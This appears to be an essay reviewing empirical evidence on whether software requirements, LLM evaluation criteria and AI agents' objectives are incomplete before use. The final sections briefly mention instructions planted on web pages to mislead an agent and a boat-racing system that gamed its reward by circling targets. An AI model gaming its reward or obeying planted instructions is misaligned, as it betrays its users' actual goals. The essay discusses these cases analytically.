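Testing can reveal new requirements before software is in use, which counts against the idea that people can discover them only through use. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) examined 463 reports from the testing of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers before their launch in 2003. In 46 cases the engineers added a requirement to the software, and in three they added one to the operating procedures. One new requirement was that a component should wait for a motor to finish its first move before starting work. These 49 cases were about 11% of the reports, compared with just under 10% of the critical reports after launch on the other seven spacecraft.

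The percentages are not directly comparable, because the testing reports cover problems of every severity and concern different spacecraft. They also don't measure what share of all requirements people discover at each stage. But they show that engineers can find many missing requirements by running software before its real users depend on it.

Earlier work at the laboratory supports the same conclusion. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog post about a 1993 paper by Lutz, reports that testing uncovered 87 safety-related software errors in the Voyager spacecraft and 122 in Galileo. Lutz and Mikulski recall that most of the critical anomalies in that study involved requirements or the interfaces between components. Because critical reports after launch led only to additions to the requirements and never to corrections, Lutz and Mikulski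 suggest that testing had been effective at removing faulty requirements. That is plausible, but some faulty requirements may never have caused a critical anomaly.

A spacecraft is an unusual product, with few users and many careful engineers. Lutz and Mikulski mention a study by Søren Lauesen and Otto Vinter with a rather different result. Lauesen and Vinter examined 200 of the 800 defect reports received a few months after a product's release and found that missing requirements were the most frequent cause. This is better evidence for Humphrey than the spacecraft data because it covers ordinary complaints as well as critical ones. However, the study covers only one product, and the number of reports does not show how many of the missing requirements an analyst could have found by asking.

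In 1976 Bell and Thayer published an analysis of problems in requirements documents, including those of a large ballistic missile defence system. Reviewers had found requirements that were missing, wrong, unclear or inconsistent with one another. Bell and Thayer concluded that requirements do not arise naturally and that people have to engineer them and keep reviewing them. Because the reviewers found the defects by examining documents, the study shows that much incompleteness can be removed before anyone uses the system, although writers sometimes cite it as evidence that requirements are inevitably incomplete.

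### Projects that recorded why their requirements changed

In *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (2004), Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell followed one release of a large commercial tool for developing software. About 180 developers worked on the release, using a waterfall process. Over 16 months, staff submitted 78 formal change requests, 42 of which concerned requirements.

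The researchers measured volatility by dividing the number of requirements added, deleted or modified in a period by the total number of requirements:

$$\text{volatility} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{deleted} + \text{modified}}{\text{total requirements}}$$

If a project has 200 requirements and its staff add four, delete two and modify six in a month, volatility for that month is $12/200 = 6\%$. On the actual project, volatility peaked at almost 17% in May 2002, when the staff were finishing the analysis and reviewing the requirements documents. It fell below 7% in the following months and reached zero by November.

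Of the 42 requests, 37 made a single kind of change, and 21 of those added requirements. The most common reason for an addition was improving the design (eight requests), followed by enhancing the product's functions (six). Only two requests added what the researchers classified as a missing requirement. Several of the remaining changes only clarified the wording.

On this evidence, developers learned most about the requirements by reading and discussing documents. This is only weak evidence against Humphrey's principle, because the records stop at release and cannot include anything customers discovered afterwards. The product also had earlier releases, and two of the additions fixed defects from them, so some of what people learned by using one version became a requirement for the next.

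A software company with about 300 staff and offices in England and Ireland kept fuller records of a project in the government sector. It built the system between April 2009 and August 2010, again by the waterfall method, and recorded the cause and value of each change and the effort it took. Only 40 of the finished system's 240 requirements never changed. The company made 282 changes, which took about 2,400 of the project's 4,222 working days.

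The company and the researchers working with it grouped the changes by source. Some followed from events in the customer's organisation. Others changed the vision, meaning what the product was supposed to do for the customer. Changes to the requirements specification came from a better understanding of the customer's detailed needs, and changes to the solution came from technical problems.

Users had a large part in these discoveries. User acceptance testing, in which the customer's staff try the finished system before accepting it, accounted for 38% of the cost of all changes and more than half of the specification changes. Half of the changes to the vision arose when somebody reviewed part of the system or saw it demonstrated. The project is a good example of Humphrey's principle if such trials count as use. All 282 changes came before anyone did real work with the delivered system, so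 none would count under a stricter definition.

The project manager also judged how easily the team could have found each change earlier. With better techniques, the team might have found many of the specification changes, such as alterations to a screen's layout. But a change to the list of supported web browsers, which followed a study of what the customer's staff were using, would have been nearly impossible to anticipate. The manager put 26% of the organisational changes in this least controllable group, compared with 4% of the vision changes and 2% of the specification changes. The company thought that much of the change to the organisation and the vision would have happened however carefully it had analysed the requirements.

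All the changes that the customer rated highest in value came from the organisation or the vision. The customer rated about half of all the changes as having very low value, and most of these concerned the specification. Extra analysis would mostly have found the less important changes, so counting changes makes it look more useful than it would have been. However, many of the organisational changes were mutable in Harker's sense, so they do not support Humphrey's principle.

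The manager's judgments may be biased by hindsight, which makes it easy to think that somebody should have spotted a change, or by a preference for blaming events outside the project. An experiment would avoid relying on these judgments. Two teams could analyse the same system, one with several times the usual budget, and after a year of use researchers could compare which requirements each team had missed. This would be expensive, but it would directly measure how much additional effort can achieve.

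*Observational Models of Requirements Evolution* (Felici, 2004) covers a longer history, analysing changes to the requirements of a safety-critical avionics (aircraft electronics) system up to its 22nd software release. Felici's work, some of it with Stuart Anderson, used measures such as the requirements maturity index, the share of requirements that did not change since the previous release. In the example above, with 12 changes to 200 requirements, the index is 94%. Felici also compared the system's functions with one another, since one part of a system may settle long before another.

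Such an index can show whether requirements are settling down, as Humphrey's principle would lead one to expect when users gain experience, but it cannot show why. A high index may mean that the document finally contains what people need, or that the customer has stopped paying for changes. A low one may reflect complaints from pilots, new hardware or engineers rewording unclear sentences. Users also may not have used each of the twenty-two releases, because a team may release software for testing long before it flies.

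### What practitioners report

The best-known survey is NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering"), which Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner started in Germany in 2012 and later extended to other countries. In the 2014–15 round, respondents from 228 companies in ten countries picked the five most serious problems from a list. 48% of them chose incomplete or hidden requirements, more than any other problem. About a third chose "moving targets", meaning goals, processes or requirements that keep changing.

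This supports the claim that incomplete requirements are a common problem. It is much weaker evidence for Humphrey's principle, because "incomplete or hidden" covers very different situations. An analyst would choose that answer if a finance department discovered after a month that it needed overtime broken down by department, which is the kind of incompleteness Humphrey described, but also if the department mentioned overtime at the first meeting and the analyst forgot to write it down.

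Respondents said the causes of their problems included lack of time and lack of experience. A company could address both, so the answers favour the empirical reading over the in-principle one. But people are not always good at explaining their own projects. An analyst who missed a requirement may blame a lack of time when no amount of time would have helped, and one who did the job badly may say that the customer did not know what it wanted. The 2018 round reached 42 countries, which makes the results more representative but does not make respondents' explanations more accurate.

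Surveys also depend on memory, and people will remember a painful late change better than the hundred requirements that everyone got right at the start. Asking respondents to choose the worst problems makes it impossible to estimate how often those problems occur. A problem that ruins one project in twenty could rank above one that causes mild trouble in every project.

Machine learning may make incomplete requirements more common. Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries for *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023). The respondents' main difficulties included managing customers' expectations and matching requirements to the available data. They also reported unclear goals, poor understanding of the business and little involvement from customers.

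Two kinds of uncertainty seem to be mixed together here. Suppose a bank wants a program to detect fraudulent payments. Its developers may not know whether they can catch 90% of the fraud until they have trained a model on the bank's data. This uncertainty about feasibility would exist even if the bank knew exactly what it wanted. The bank may also not know how many honest customers it is willing to inconvenience until some of them complain, and this is the sort of need Humphrey had in mind. The survey shows that practitioners struggle to set requirements for such systems, but not how much of the difficulty comes from each kind of uncertainty. Studies in which people state requirements for language models and then judge the outputs can separate the two more directly.

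### Systems whose requirements were known in advance

Evidence against Humphrey's principle should come from systems whose requirements were complete before they went into use. Researchers are less likely to study these systems, since people rarely write a case study because users asked for nothing more. Still, there are some promising candidates.

Tokeneer is a system that checks a person's identity card and fingerprint before unlocking a door. The British company Praxis wrote a version of part of it for the US National Security Agency in 2003, starting with a precise mathematical specification. People who examined the software later found very few errors in it, which shows that a team can settle a specification early and deliver what it describes. But the agency commissioned the work to demonstrate the method, and the function was already familiar from an earlier system. Nobody learned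 what guards and office workers would have wanted after using the system for a year.

A specification can also stay stable because the contract makes changes difficult. If a customer has to pay for each alteration, its staff may put up with an awkward program and keep a spreadsheet to do what the program can't. The written requirements stay the same while the staff's needs go unmet. Besides checking that the document was stable, researchers would therefore have to ask users, after they had worked with the system for a while, whether anything was missing.

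Re-implementations are stronger counterexamples. In October 2025 the Linux distribution Ubuntu replaced many of its basic command-line programs with versions rewritten in the programming language Rust. It was clear from the beginning that the new programs should behave like the old ones. Soon after the release, people discovered that the new `date` command gave the current time when scripts used it to look up the time a file had last changed, which stopped some machines from checking for updates automatically. The mistake was serious, but it taught nobody anything new about what users needed, because the old command already handled this correctly and anyone could have compared the two.

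Such a system does not refute Humphrey, since he limited his claim to new systems. It also fits rather well with his explanation that use reveals requirements. The developers could know the requirements in advance because millions of people had already used the old programs for decades.

Much the same is true of software written to a published standard. An engineer designing a chip for floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers calculate with fractions, can follow the 1985 IEEE standard, which precisely specifies the result of each basic operation. Its writers had seen how earlier machines calculated and what went wrong, but the standard did not cover everything that people turned out to need. Banks wanted decimal formats because a binary format cannot store an amount of money such as 0.10 exactly, yet a chip could meet every requirement of the 1985 standard without offering them.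 A revision in 2008 added these formats.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the rules for how computers communicate over the internet, has been openly cautious about such gaps. Under its 1996 procedures, a protocol could become a "Draft Standard" only after at least two independent implementations had worked together and people had enough experience of operating it. The requirements could, however, be as complete as the standard itself for someone who implemented the protocol afterwards.

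The word "new" therefore excludes most of these counterexamples, and for a good reason. But it could also make Humphrey's principle untestable, if a supporter decides that a system was not really new whenever its requirements turn out to have been complete. The test for whether a system is new therefore has to be fixed beforehand. A reasonable test is that a system is new if none of its users have worked with a system that does the same job. By this test, the first online booking system at a clinic is new even if its programmers have built ten others, although their experience would let them predict many of the clinic's needs.

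In the government project, the company rated how new each requirement was to the customer's business. These ratings had almost no correlation with the total amount of change (0.08). Newer requirements changed more for organisational reasons (a correlation of 0.42) but somewhat less to fix problems with the specification, perhaps because the analysts took more care over unfamiliar requirements than familiar ones. The result suggests that newness is only part of the explanation, but it concerns requirements within one system, so it does not show whether new systems have more late requirements than old ones.

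The word "users" excludes less than it might seem to. An echo service's users are the network engineers who rely on it, and a spacecraft's users are the operators who send it commands. It would be more natural to exclude a component that only another program calls, such as a routine that sorts a list, though the programmer who calls it could be described as its user. The echo service and the sorting routine were presumably new once. If their first users found nothing missing, as seems likely for something so simple, both are counterexamples to a strict reading of Humphrey's sentence.

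Humphrey would probably not have been troubled by this, because he was writing about systems large enough to need a design process. For those systems, the field studies support a more modest version of his principle, in which reviewers and testers find many missing requirements before release, users find more in trials, and some important ones still appear later. The clearest evidence against this version would be a large system that met a definition of "new" fixed in advance, and whose users had freely looked for missing functions over a long period and found none that mattered. None of the cases described here meets that standard, and one that did would refute only the claim that such a system is impossible. To show that late discovery is not the normal result, researchers would need to follow many large, new systems from the first requirements document into ordinary use.

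## Studies of people stating requirements for language models

When a requirement turned up late in the field studies, it was often unclear whether people had just learned what they needed or had known all along and failed to communicate it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this question easier to study. People write an instruction, called a prompt, and see the output within seconds, without relying on an analyst to remember what they said. Researchers can also record what people ask for before and after they see any output.

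### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners who had built products with language models use a tool called EvalGen to set up automatic checks on a model's work. The model had to pick up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, out of each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without treating hashtags as entities. EvalGen suggests criteria, then writes several possible tests for each one while the participant marks outputs as good or bad. It keeps the tests that agree best with those marks.

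Marking the outputs changed the criteria the participants were using to mark them, which Shankar and colleagues called *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they noticed a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had a criterion that the entities should be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with an exception, but after seeing more outputs they required only *most* of the entities to be proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

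Shankar and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully settle the criteria until people have judged some of the model's outputs. This is a claim about what is possible in principle, much like Humphrey's. They doubted that the criteria would have settled with more than the 40 minutes allowed for grading, because participants had adapted their criteria to the particular outputs they had seen, and new outputs would keep coming. They compared this to courts, which never finish refining their standards because new cases keep arriving.

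The observations support a weaker claim. The researchers supplied the task, and only three participants changed the prompt, so most were judging outputs they had no use for. Someone who has never needed to extract entities from tweets probably has few settled views about how it should be done. Eight of the nine participants were also pleasantly surprised by how well EvalGen's suggested criteria, which it had generated from the prompt, matched what they wanted. This suggests that people can recognise many of their criteria without grading anything, though these participants had glanced over the outputs first.

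The change from "all" to "most" may not be a change in what people wanted, either. The two participants may still have preferred outputs with only proper nouns but decided that the model couldn't produce them. In that case they learned what was feasible, as the bank would have to learn how much fraud a model can catch. They could have written the criterion beforehand as "all proper nouns if the model can do it, and otherwise most".

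### Extensions and partial counterexamples

Later researchers varied the experiment's task and participants. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts, lay users and language models all wrote criteria before and after seeing outputs. Their lists became more alike afterwards, often because all three groups had drawn on features of the outputs. For example, experts who had first asked for clinical or instructional precision added criteria about encouragement after seeing encouraging outputs. This supports Shankar and colleagues' finding that criteria depend on the outputs people see. It also means that the experts may have started wanting encouragement because of the outputs, rather than realizing that they had wanted it all along.

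*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, provides a partial counterexample. Experts helping to build a chatbot reviewed draft criteria, suggested changes and looked at sample outputs with automatic scores. When they later used the chatbot, they raised some usability problems, but nobody made major structural changes to the criteria. So criteria can settle, at least for a while, which counts against the comparison with courts. But the experts had already seen some outputs, so the study doesn't show that they could have settled the criteria without seeing any.

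People also seem to add to their wishes much more often than they reverse them. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) asked 75 people, without preparing them, to write a story, poem or personal essay with a language model over at least eight turns. Only four of the conversations (5.3%) contained a genuine reversal of preference. This fits Humphrey's original claim that early requirements are incomplete better than it fits his later warning that they are almost certainly wrong. However, a short writing task is very different from the systems he had in mind.

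Some apparent drift may be inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Without telling them, they included one idea both times. The two ratings of the unchanged idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of about 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points, so the smallest change in one person's rating that can confidently be distinguished from noise is

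$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4 \text{ points}$$

A researcher who gave an idea 5 in March and 8 in April may therefore not have changed their standards. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other criteria, and found no significant change in those weights. They described the priorities as stable and the overall strictness as shifting. Even the shift in strictness is uncertain, because the average rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−0.12 to 1.01). The questionnaire fixed the eight criteria in advance, so researchers could not add new ones, and adding criteria is the kind of drift most relevant to Humphrey.

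Noise is a poor explanation for why one of Shankar's participants changed a mark from bad to good if the participant also stated a new rule and gave a reason for it. Noise could explain a changed mark alone.

Most of these studies concern what people learn by looking at outputs, whereas Humphrey wrote about use. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) comes closer to studying use. Eight people recorded 182 conversations with language models over two weeks, and the researchers asked them to rate answers again about 44 hours after the first rating. Some participants changed their ratings after running the code or trying the advice, and said that only then could they tell how useful an answer was in practice. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can approve of an answer on first reading without having identified everything they need.

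### A rubric before and after ten outputs

In this invented example, a clinic receptionist wants a language model to answer patients who ask to move an appointment. She writes a short rubric, uses it to grade ten replies, and then revises it. The last column gives what she would have said about each criterion if asked before she saw any replies.

| Criterion | Before | After ten replies | Her answer if asked beforehand |
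|---|---|---|---|
| Time | States the new date and time | Unchanged | "Obviously" |
| Length | At most 80 words | At most 120 words | "80 should be plenty" |
| Privacy | Not listed | Doesn't name the reason for the appointment | "It must never do that" |
| Reminder | Not listed | Offers to send a text message the day before | "I hadn't thought about it" |

The receptionist already had the privacy criterion, which has been a clinic rule for years. She remembered it when the fourth reply mentioned a "fertility consultation" in an email that a patient's family might read. She formed the reminder criterion when she saw the seventh reply offer a text message and liked the idea. She may have changed the length limit because she learned that a helpful reply needs more than 80 words, or because she had grown tired of rejecting good replies.

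A researcher would normally have only the two middle columns, where privacy and the reminder look identical because both are absent before grading and present after it. Real records have the same gap. *Promptile* (2026) examined 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users. One user first asked for a narrative presentation that newcomers could follow, and later for "storytelling expression for academic settings". The user may have had an academic audience in mind from the start, or may not have realised that it mattered until an output sounded wrong.

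The procedure in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) would help a little. It starts from a baseline rubric, collects experts' criticisms of outputs, and adds a criterion only where the criticisms expose a gap. This shows which criteria the baseline rubric lacked, but not whether the experts already had them in mind before they saw the outputs.

Researchers could fill in the missing column by asking people beforehand, but the question "should the reply offer a reminder?" may create the wish. A better design would use two groups. The first would grade outputs and write down its criteria. The second would see only a checklist of those criteria and mark the ones that matter. If the second group chose the privacy rule as often as the first, people evidently don't need to see outputs to arrive at it. It would not matter much whether the checklist had reminded them of the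 rule or suggested it, since either way a question can bring out the need before people use the system.

Luck also affects which criteria appear. If one reply in 20 names the reason for the appointment, the receptionist has a $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$ chance of seeing at least one such reply among ten, so she would more likely than not finish without the privacy rule. One of Shankar's participants thought EvalGen should make everybody look at 20 outputs first, which would raise the chance to about 0.64.

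Designers of grading tools have mostly accepted criteria drift and now try to support it. For example, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), by the designers of a scoring tool called Attune, criticises several earlier tools for requiring users to specify their criteria upfront.

### Requirements that prompts leave out

People may also know a requirement and leave it out of the prompt. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond to such prompts. They compiled 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One travel requirement was to warn about the weather. They took requirements from prompts published online, and had a language model brainstorm possible failures and look for faults in the outputs of three smaller models. They then kept every requirement that at least one of three people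 considered important.

Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated only some of the requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for formatting requirements (70.7%) and lowest for requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as the weather warning. Developers did not seem to know which requirements to state, since the models would have met 65.2% of those in existing prompts without being told.

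This good behaviour could be lost when a model was updated. When the researchers compared successive versions of the same models, 5.9% of unstated requirements regressed by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A developer who had never written that requirement down, because the model always met it, would have had no warning of the change.

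Writing every requirement into the prompt, the obvious remedy, caused a different problem. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller model, Llama 3.3. These averages are for individual requirements, and outputs satisfy the whole list much more rarely. If failures were independent, which is surely not quite true, an output would meet all 19 requirements with probability $0.987^{19} \approx 0.78$ at the single-requirement rate but only $0.85^{19} \approx 0.05$ at GPT-4o's lower rate.

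Some failures came from conflicting requirements, but Yang and colleagues attributed many others to the models' limited ability to follow long instructions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably cope better with long lists. The researchers also found that an automatic search for the best subset of requirements to state improved accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by over 40%. The search measures each prompt against the full list, so it can't find a requirement that nobody has listed.

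A short prompt is therefore poor evidence that its author doesn't know what they want. The author may be relying on the model to fill in what is obvious, or may have left things out so that it follows the rest more closely. Yang and colleagues' experiment starts from a finished list of needs and involves no users, so it doesn't test Humphrey's principle. But it shows that someone with a complete list still has to decide how much of it to write down.

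### Coding agents and users who add requirements later

Coding agents are language models that edit files, run programs and test the results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with such agents. Users of Claude Code, the most common agent in these sessions, interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they afterwards corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

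Many of these corrections probably did not come from new requirements, because an agent that breaks a working button needs correcting even if its instructions were perfect. The agent also asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users may have been supplying facts they would have given earlier if asked.

The types of user that Baumann and colleagues distinguished give a better indication. The most common were "expert nitpickers", who corrected the agent in detail but kept a stable goal. "Mind changers", who redirected the goal during the session, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code and 8.0% of the others, or about 7% overall. This is close to the rate of reversals in the writing study, although the two measures are different. The figures are approximate, because a language model assigned the types and the developers had volunteered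 to publish their sessions. People with a stable goal may also start with incomplete requirements. For example, someone who wants a booking page throughout the session may discover partway through that it needs a limit on bookings.

Researchers have used such sessions to build more realistic tests for agents. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns real sessions into repeatable tasks, and *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) provides simulated users who have their own goals and can inspect the agent's work. These tests reflect how people often start with vague requests and revise them when they see the result. But in most such tests, the designers fix the requirements beforehand and measure how well an agent copes as the user *reveals* them.

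In one session from *UserSWE* (2026), a simulated user asks for an option to return a date as text, because the program can't save the date object it currently produces. The agent adds an option with one standard format, then makes the format selectable when the user asks for that. Finally, the user complains that the program still rejects calls that use an argument named `pattern`. The agent adds the argument, and all the acceptance tests pass. Real conversations often go like this, but the simulated user didn't discover what it needed during the session. The tests required `pattern` from the start, and the user hadn't mentioned it.

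Other tests share this feature. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) reconstructed hidden requirements from existing software documents and then tested whether agents asked about them. In *Asuka-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe that many requirements become clear only when users react to an intermediate result. In their test, however, a language model plays the user and turns the results of prepared checks into feedback. The best agent completed 52% of the 50 web projects after three rounds. The test is useful for measuring agents, but it can't show how often real users discover new needs.

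*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares giving an agent all the requirements at once with giving it the same requirements in stages. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) also adds requirements in stages and keeps testing the earlier ones. If an agent does worse when requirements arrive late, then the delay hurts its performance, but only studies of people with real needs can show whether those people could have stated the requirements earlier.

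*SWE-Shift* (2026) distinguishes 12 kinds of change. It separates disclosing further requirements under the same goal from revising the goal, and both from feedback that corrects an earlier mistake. If researchers labelled real sessions this way, they could at least set the mistakes aside. The disclosure category would still include both the receptionist's privacy rule and her reminder.

### Spec-driven development

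Spec-driven development has made the same question practical for programmers. A developer first writes a specification, usually with an agent's help, and then gives it to a coding agent to implement. This specification may mix requirements, descriptions of behaviour and design decisions. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, presents the case for treating it as the "source of truth", with code generated from it or checked against it. Supporters also argue that a written specification preserves intentions that would otherwise be lost with a chat session, so that colleagues can review them and later agents can read them. Toolmakers promise better quality, more predictable results or faster delivery.

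Critics object that writing the whole specification first assumes that nobody will learn anything during implementation. Swartout and Balzer made much the same point in 1982, when they described specification and implementation as inevitably intertwined. The objection applies fully to a developer who writes a long specification, hands it over and refuses to revise it.

Few developers seem to work that way. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made such tools, and analysed online discussions and 266 software projects. Some practitioners found that drafting a specification clarified what they wanted, and one read the agent's draft asking, "is that what I want?" But their intentions were not fully clear before implementation, and they revised specifications as they learned what was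 needed while building. Some who had only a vague idea built a prototype first. The critics are therefore right that people learn while building, but spec-driven development can accommodate that.

The number of recorded changes to a specification file doesn't measure how often people learned something that made the specification wrong. In the project files, 81.5% of the specification files had only one recorded change, which seems to support the critics because it suggests that nobody went back to correct them. But the most common tool in the sample moves each finished change to an archive, and the researchers' records didn't follow files that had moved. A team may also write a new specification for each change and leave the old one alone.

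Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that 82% of the specifications described new features. Developers tended to skip the method for bug fixes and small tasks, so they used written specifications mostly for work where Humphrey expected specifications to be incomplete. This may still be reasonable, because an incomplete specification can prevent many misunderstandings.

There is little measured evidence of a benefit. Most practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models over the same period. One team compared the method with direct prompting and reported online that the method used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Few independent measurements exist to compare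 with this team's account.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from the developer having thought about the goals, whether or not the agent reads the result. This resembles Berry and Wing's idea that what matters is thinking the problem through carefully a second time. An experiment could test this with three groups of developers. The first would write a specification and give it to the agent, the second would write one but withhold it from the agent, and the third would write none. If the first two groups did equally well, the value of a specification would come mainly from writing it.

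### Whether faster building weakens Humphrey's principle

Under Humphrey's principle, the requirements for a new system are fully known only after people have used it. This is still true when a coding agent builds the system in a day instead of three months, but a mistaken requirement then takes much less time to correct, which weakens the case for spending months on analysis.

Fast building shortens only part of the wait, though. The time between having an idea and learning from its use is roughly

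$$T = t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{use}}$$

where $t_{\text{use}}$ is how long people must use the system before the missing need shows itself. Suppose the clinic with online booking needs a month of use before it notices that it has to limit bookings per patient. If building takes three months, the clinic learns this after four. If an agent builds the system in a day, the clinic still waits about a month, so building has become about 90 times faster but learning only about four times faster. For the layout of a screen, which users can judge in a minute, almost the whole wait disappears.

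People also have to inspect what the agents produce. Several of Agarwal's participants said that they now had more specifications and code than they could review, and one said that verifying code took as many hours as before. A clinic could generate five booking systems in a week, but its staff would struggle to use each one for a month.

Language models can also leave fewer requirements to be discovered through use, because they reduce the work of analysis as well as programming. An agent can draft a specification in minutes, ask about cases the developer has overlooked and point out problems that similar systems have had. If the clinic's agent had asked what should happen when patients book several slots, the staff might have set a limit before the first patient logged in. If agents uncovered requirements before use often enough in new systems, the empirical reading of Humphrey's principle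 would become weaker. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. Researchers could have agents question the future users of a new system, record the resulting requirements, and count the further requirements those users have after a few months of ordinary work.

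## Whether the principles carry over to the objectives of general-purpose AI agents

A clinic manager who tells an AI agent to "cut the time patients spend waiting on the phone" is stating what she wants before she has seen any results, much as a customer does in a requirements document. This suggests a short argument for applying the principles to AI agents:

1. An agent's objective is a kind of requirement.
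2. Requirements are incomplete before use.
3. Therefore an agent's objective is incomplete before use.

If requirements are always incomplete before use, then the objectives of general-purpose AI agents are too. But the field studies support only the claim that requirements are usually incomplete, so agents' objectives could be an exception. The argument therefore needs evidence about agents in particular.

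Calling an objective a requirement is mostly right. The manager describes a condition in the world and leaves the agent to work out how to bring it about. In the notation $D, S \vdash R$, she supplies the requirement $R$, and the agent chooses its behaviour $S$ as it works, relying on its own assumptions $D$ about the clinic.

The agent also has a standing objective, which its developers try to instil during training. They may use a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and they choose it before anyone has thought of the manager's task. A standing objective doesn't have to list what people want from every task, but one that did would certainly be incomplete, because a general-purpose agent receives tasks that nobody listed beforehand.

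### Testing the principles one at a time

Humphrey limited his principle to new systems, and many tasks are not new. Someone who asks an agent to rename forty photographs by date probably knows everything they want from the result. They may forget to mention what should happen to two photographs from the same day, but that is a gap in the instruction and not in their knowledge. The manager's task is different if her clinic has never tried to shorten the wait. Suppose the agent sets up a recorded menu, and she finds a week later that older patients hang up when they hear it. She has learned something about her needs through use, just as Humphrey described. His principle therefore carries over to tasks that are new to the person setting them, with about as much support as it has for software. (Criteria drift, in which people change their standards while judging a model's outputs, adds some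 support.)

Humphrey's remedy carries over less well. Users of a booking program discover that one version lacks something they need and get it in the next. An agent plans a couple's wedding only once, so what they learn from the result comes too late to improve it.

Ziv's maxim, that uncertainty is inevitable in software processes and products, applies to agents because agents are software. But it mostly gives reason to doubt the agent rather than its objective. Developers who train an agent on a flawless objective still can't be sure the agent will pursue it in situations unlike those in training.

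In principle, Wegner's result limits an agent with web access no more than it limits ordinary software. Anyone can write a page that the agent reads, and the reply to an email depends on what the agent wrote, but the messages to an airline reservation system are unpredictable in the same way. A single rule can still cover all such inputs. For example, "never pay an invoice that the manager has not approved" divides all the agent's possible histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The agent might also download and run a program, but that program arrives as input, and web browsers have run code from web pages for decades.

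It does make the agent's assumptions about the world less reliable. A web page may be out of date, or somebody may have planted instructions there to mislead the agent. Lehman's point about unlisted assumptions describes this difficulty better than Wegner's argument does. A rule for "help the clinic" is also much harder to write than one for "never pay an unapproved invoice", but this is because people disagree or are unsure about what would help, not because there are too many streams.

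### Contracts with gaps

Economists and legal scholars have long studied a similar problem between people. An employer wants a worker to act on the employer's behalf, and a contract sets the worker's reward. Ideally, it would be a complete contingent contract, which specifies the reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts fall short of this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but neither party expects delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

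They argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI, for example, rewarded a learning system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling targets without finishing the race. The table lists most of their reasons. The last column, which is not theirs, covers whether more time and skill would close the gap.

| Why a contract has a gap | Counterpart in an agent's objective | Would more effort close it? |
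|---|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects | Partly |
| Thinking and drafting are expensive | Engineering is expensive | Yes |
| A court could not observe or verify the relevant facts | Nobody knows how to train an agent on the relevant reward | Only with new methods |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward | The gap is deliberate |
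| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | Designers expect a third party to fill it | The gap is deliberate |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe human contracts as "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", but most of their reasons only support the claim that contracts are usually incomplete. A deliberate gap may even be sensible, like the decision not to write replacement software for every instrument on a spacecraft. The comparison between contracts and AI objectives therefore gives good reason to expect gaps in objectives, but it does not prove that they are unavoidable.

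Contracts work despite their gaps because law and social norms fill them. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase anyway. Courts and custom add implied terms to the contract, and a worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

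A rule against breaking vases, or against changing the room at all, would not solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, the vase doesn't matter, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all of a community's norms into an agent is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building agents that can predict, as a worker can, what the community would consider wrong in the circumstances.

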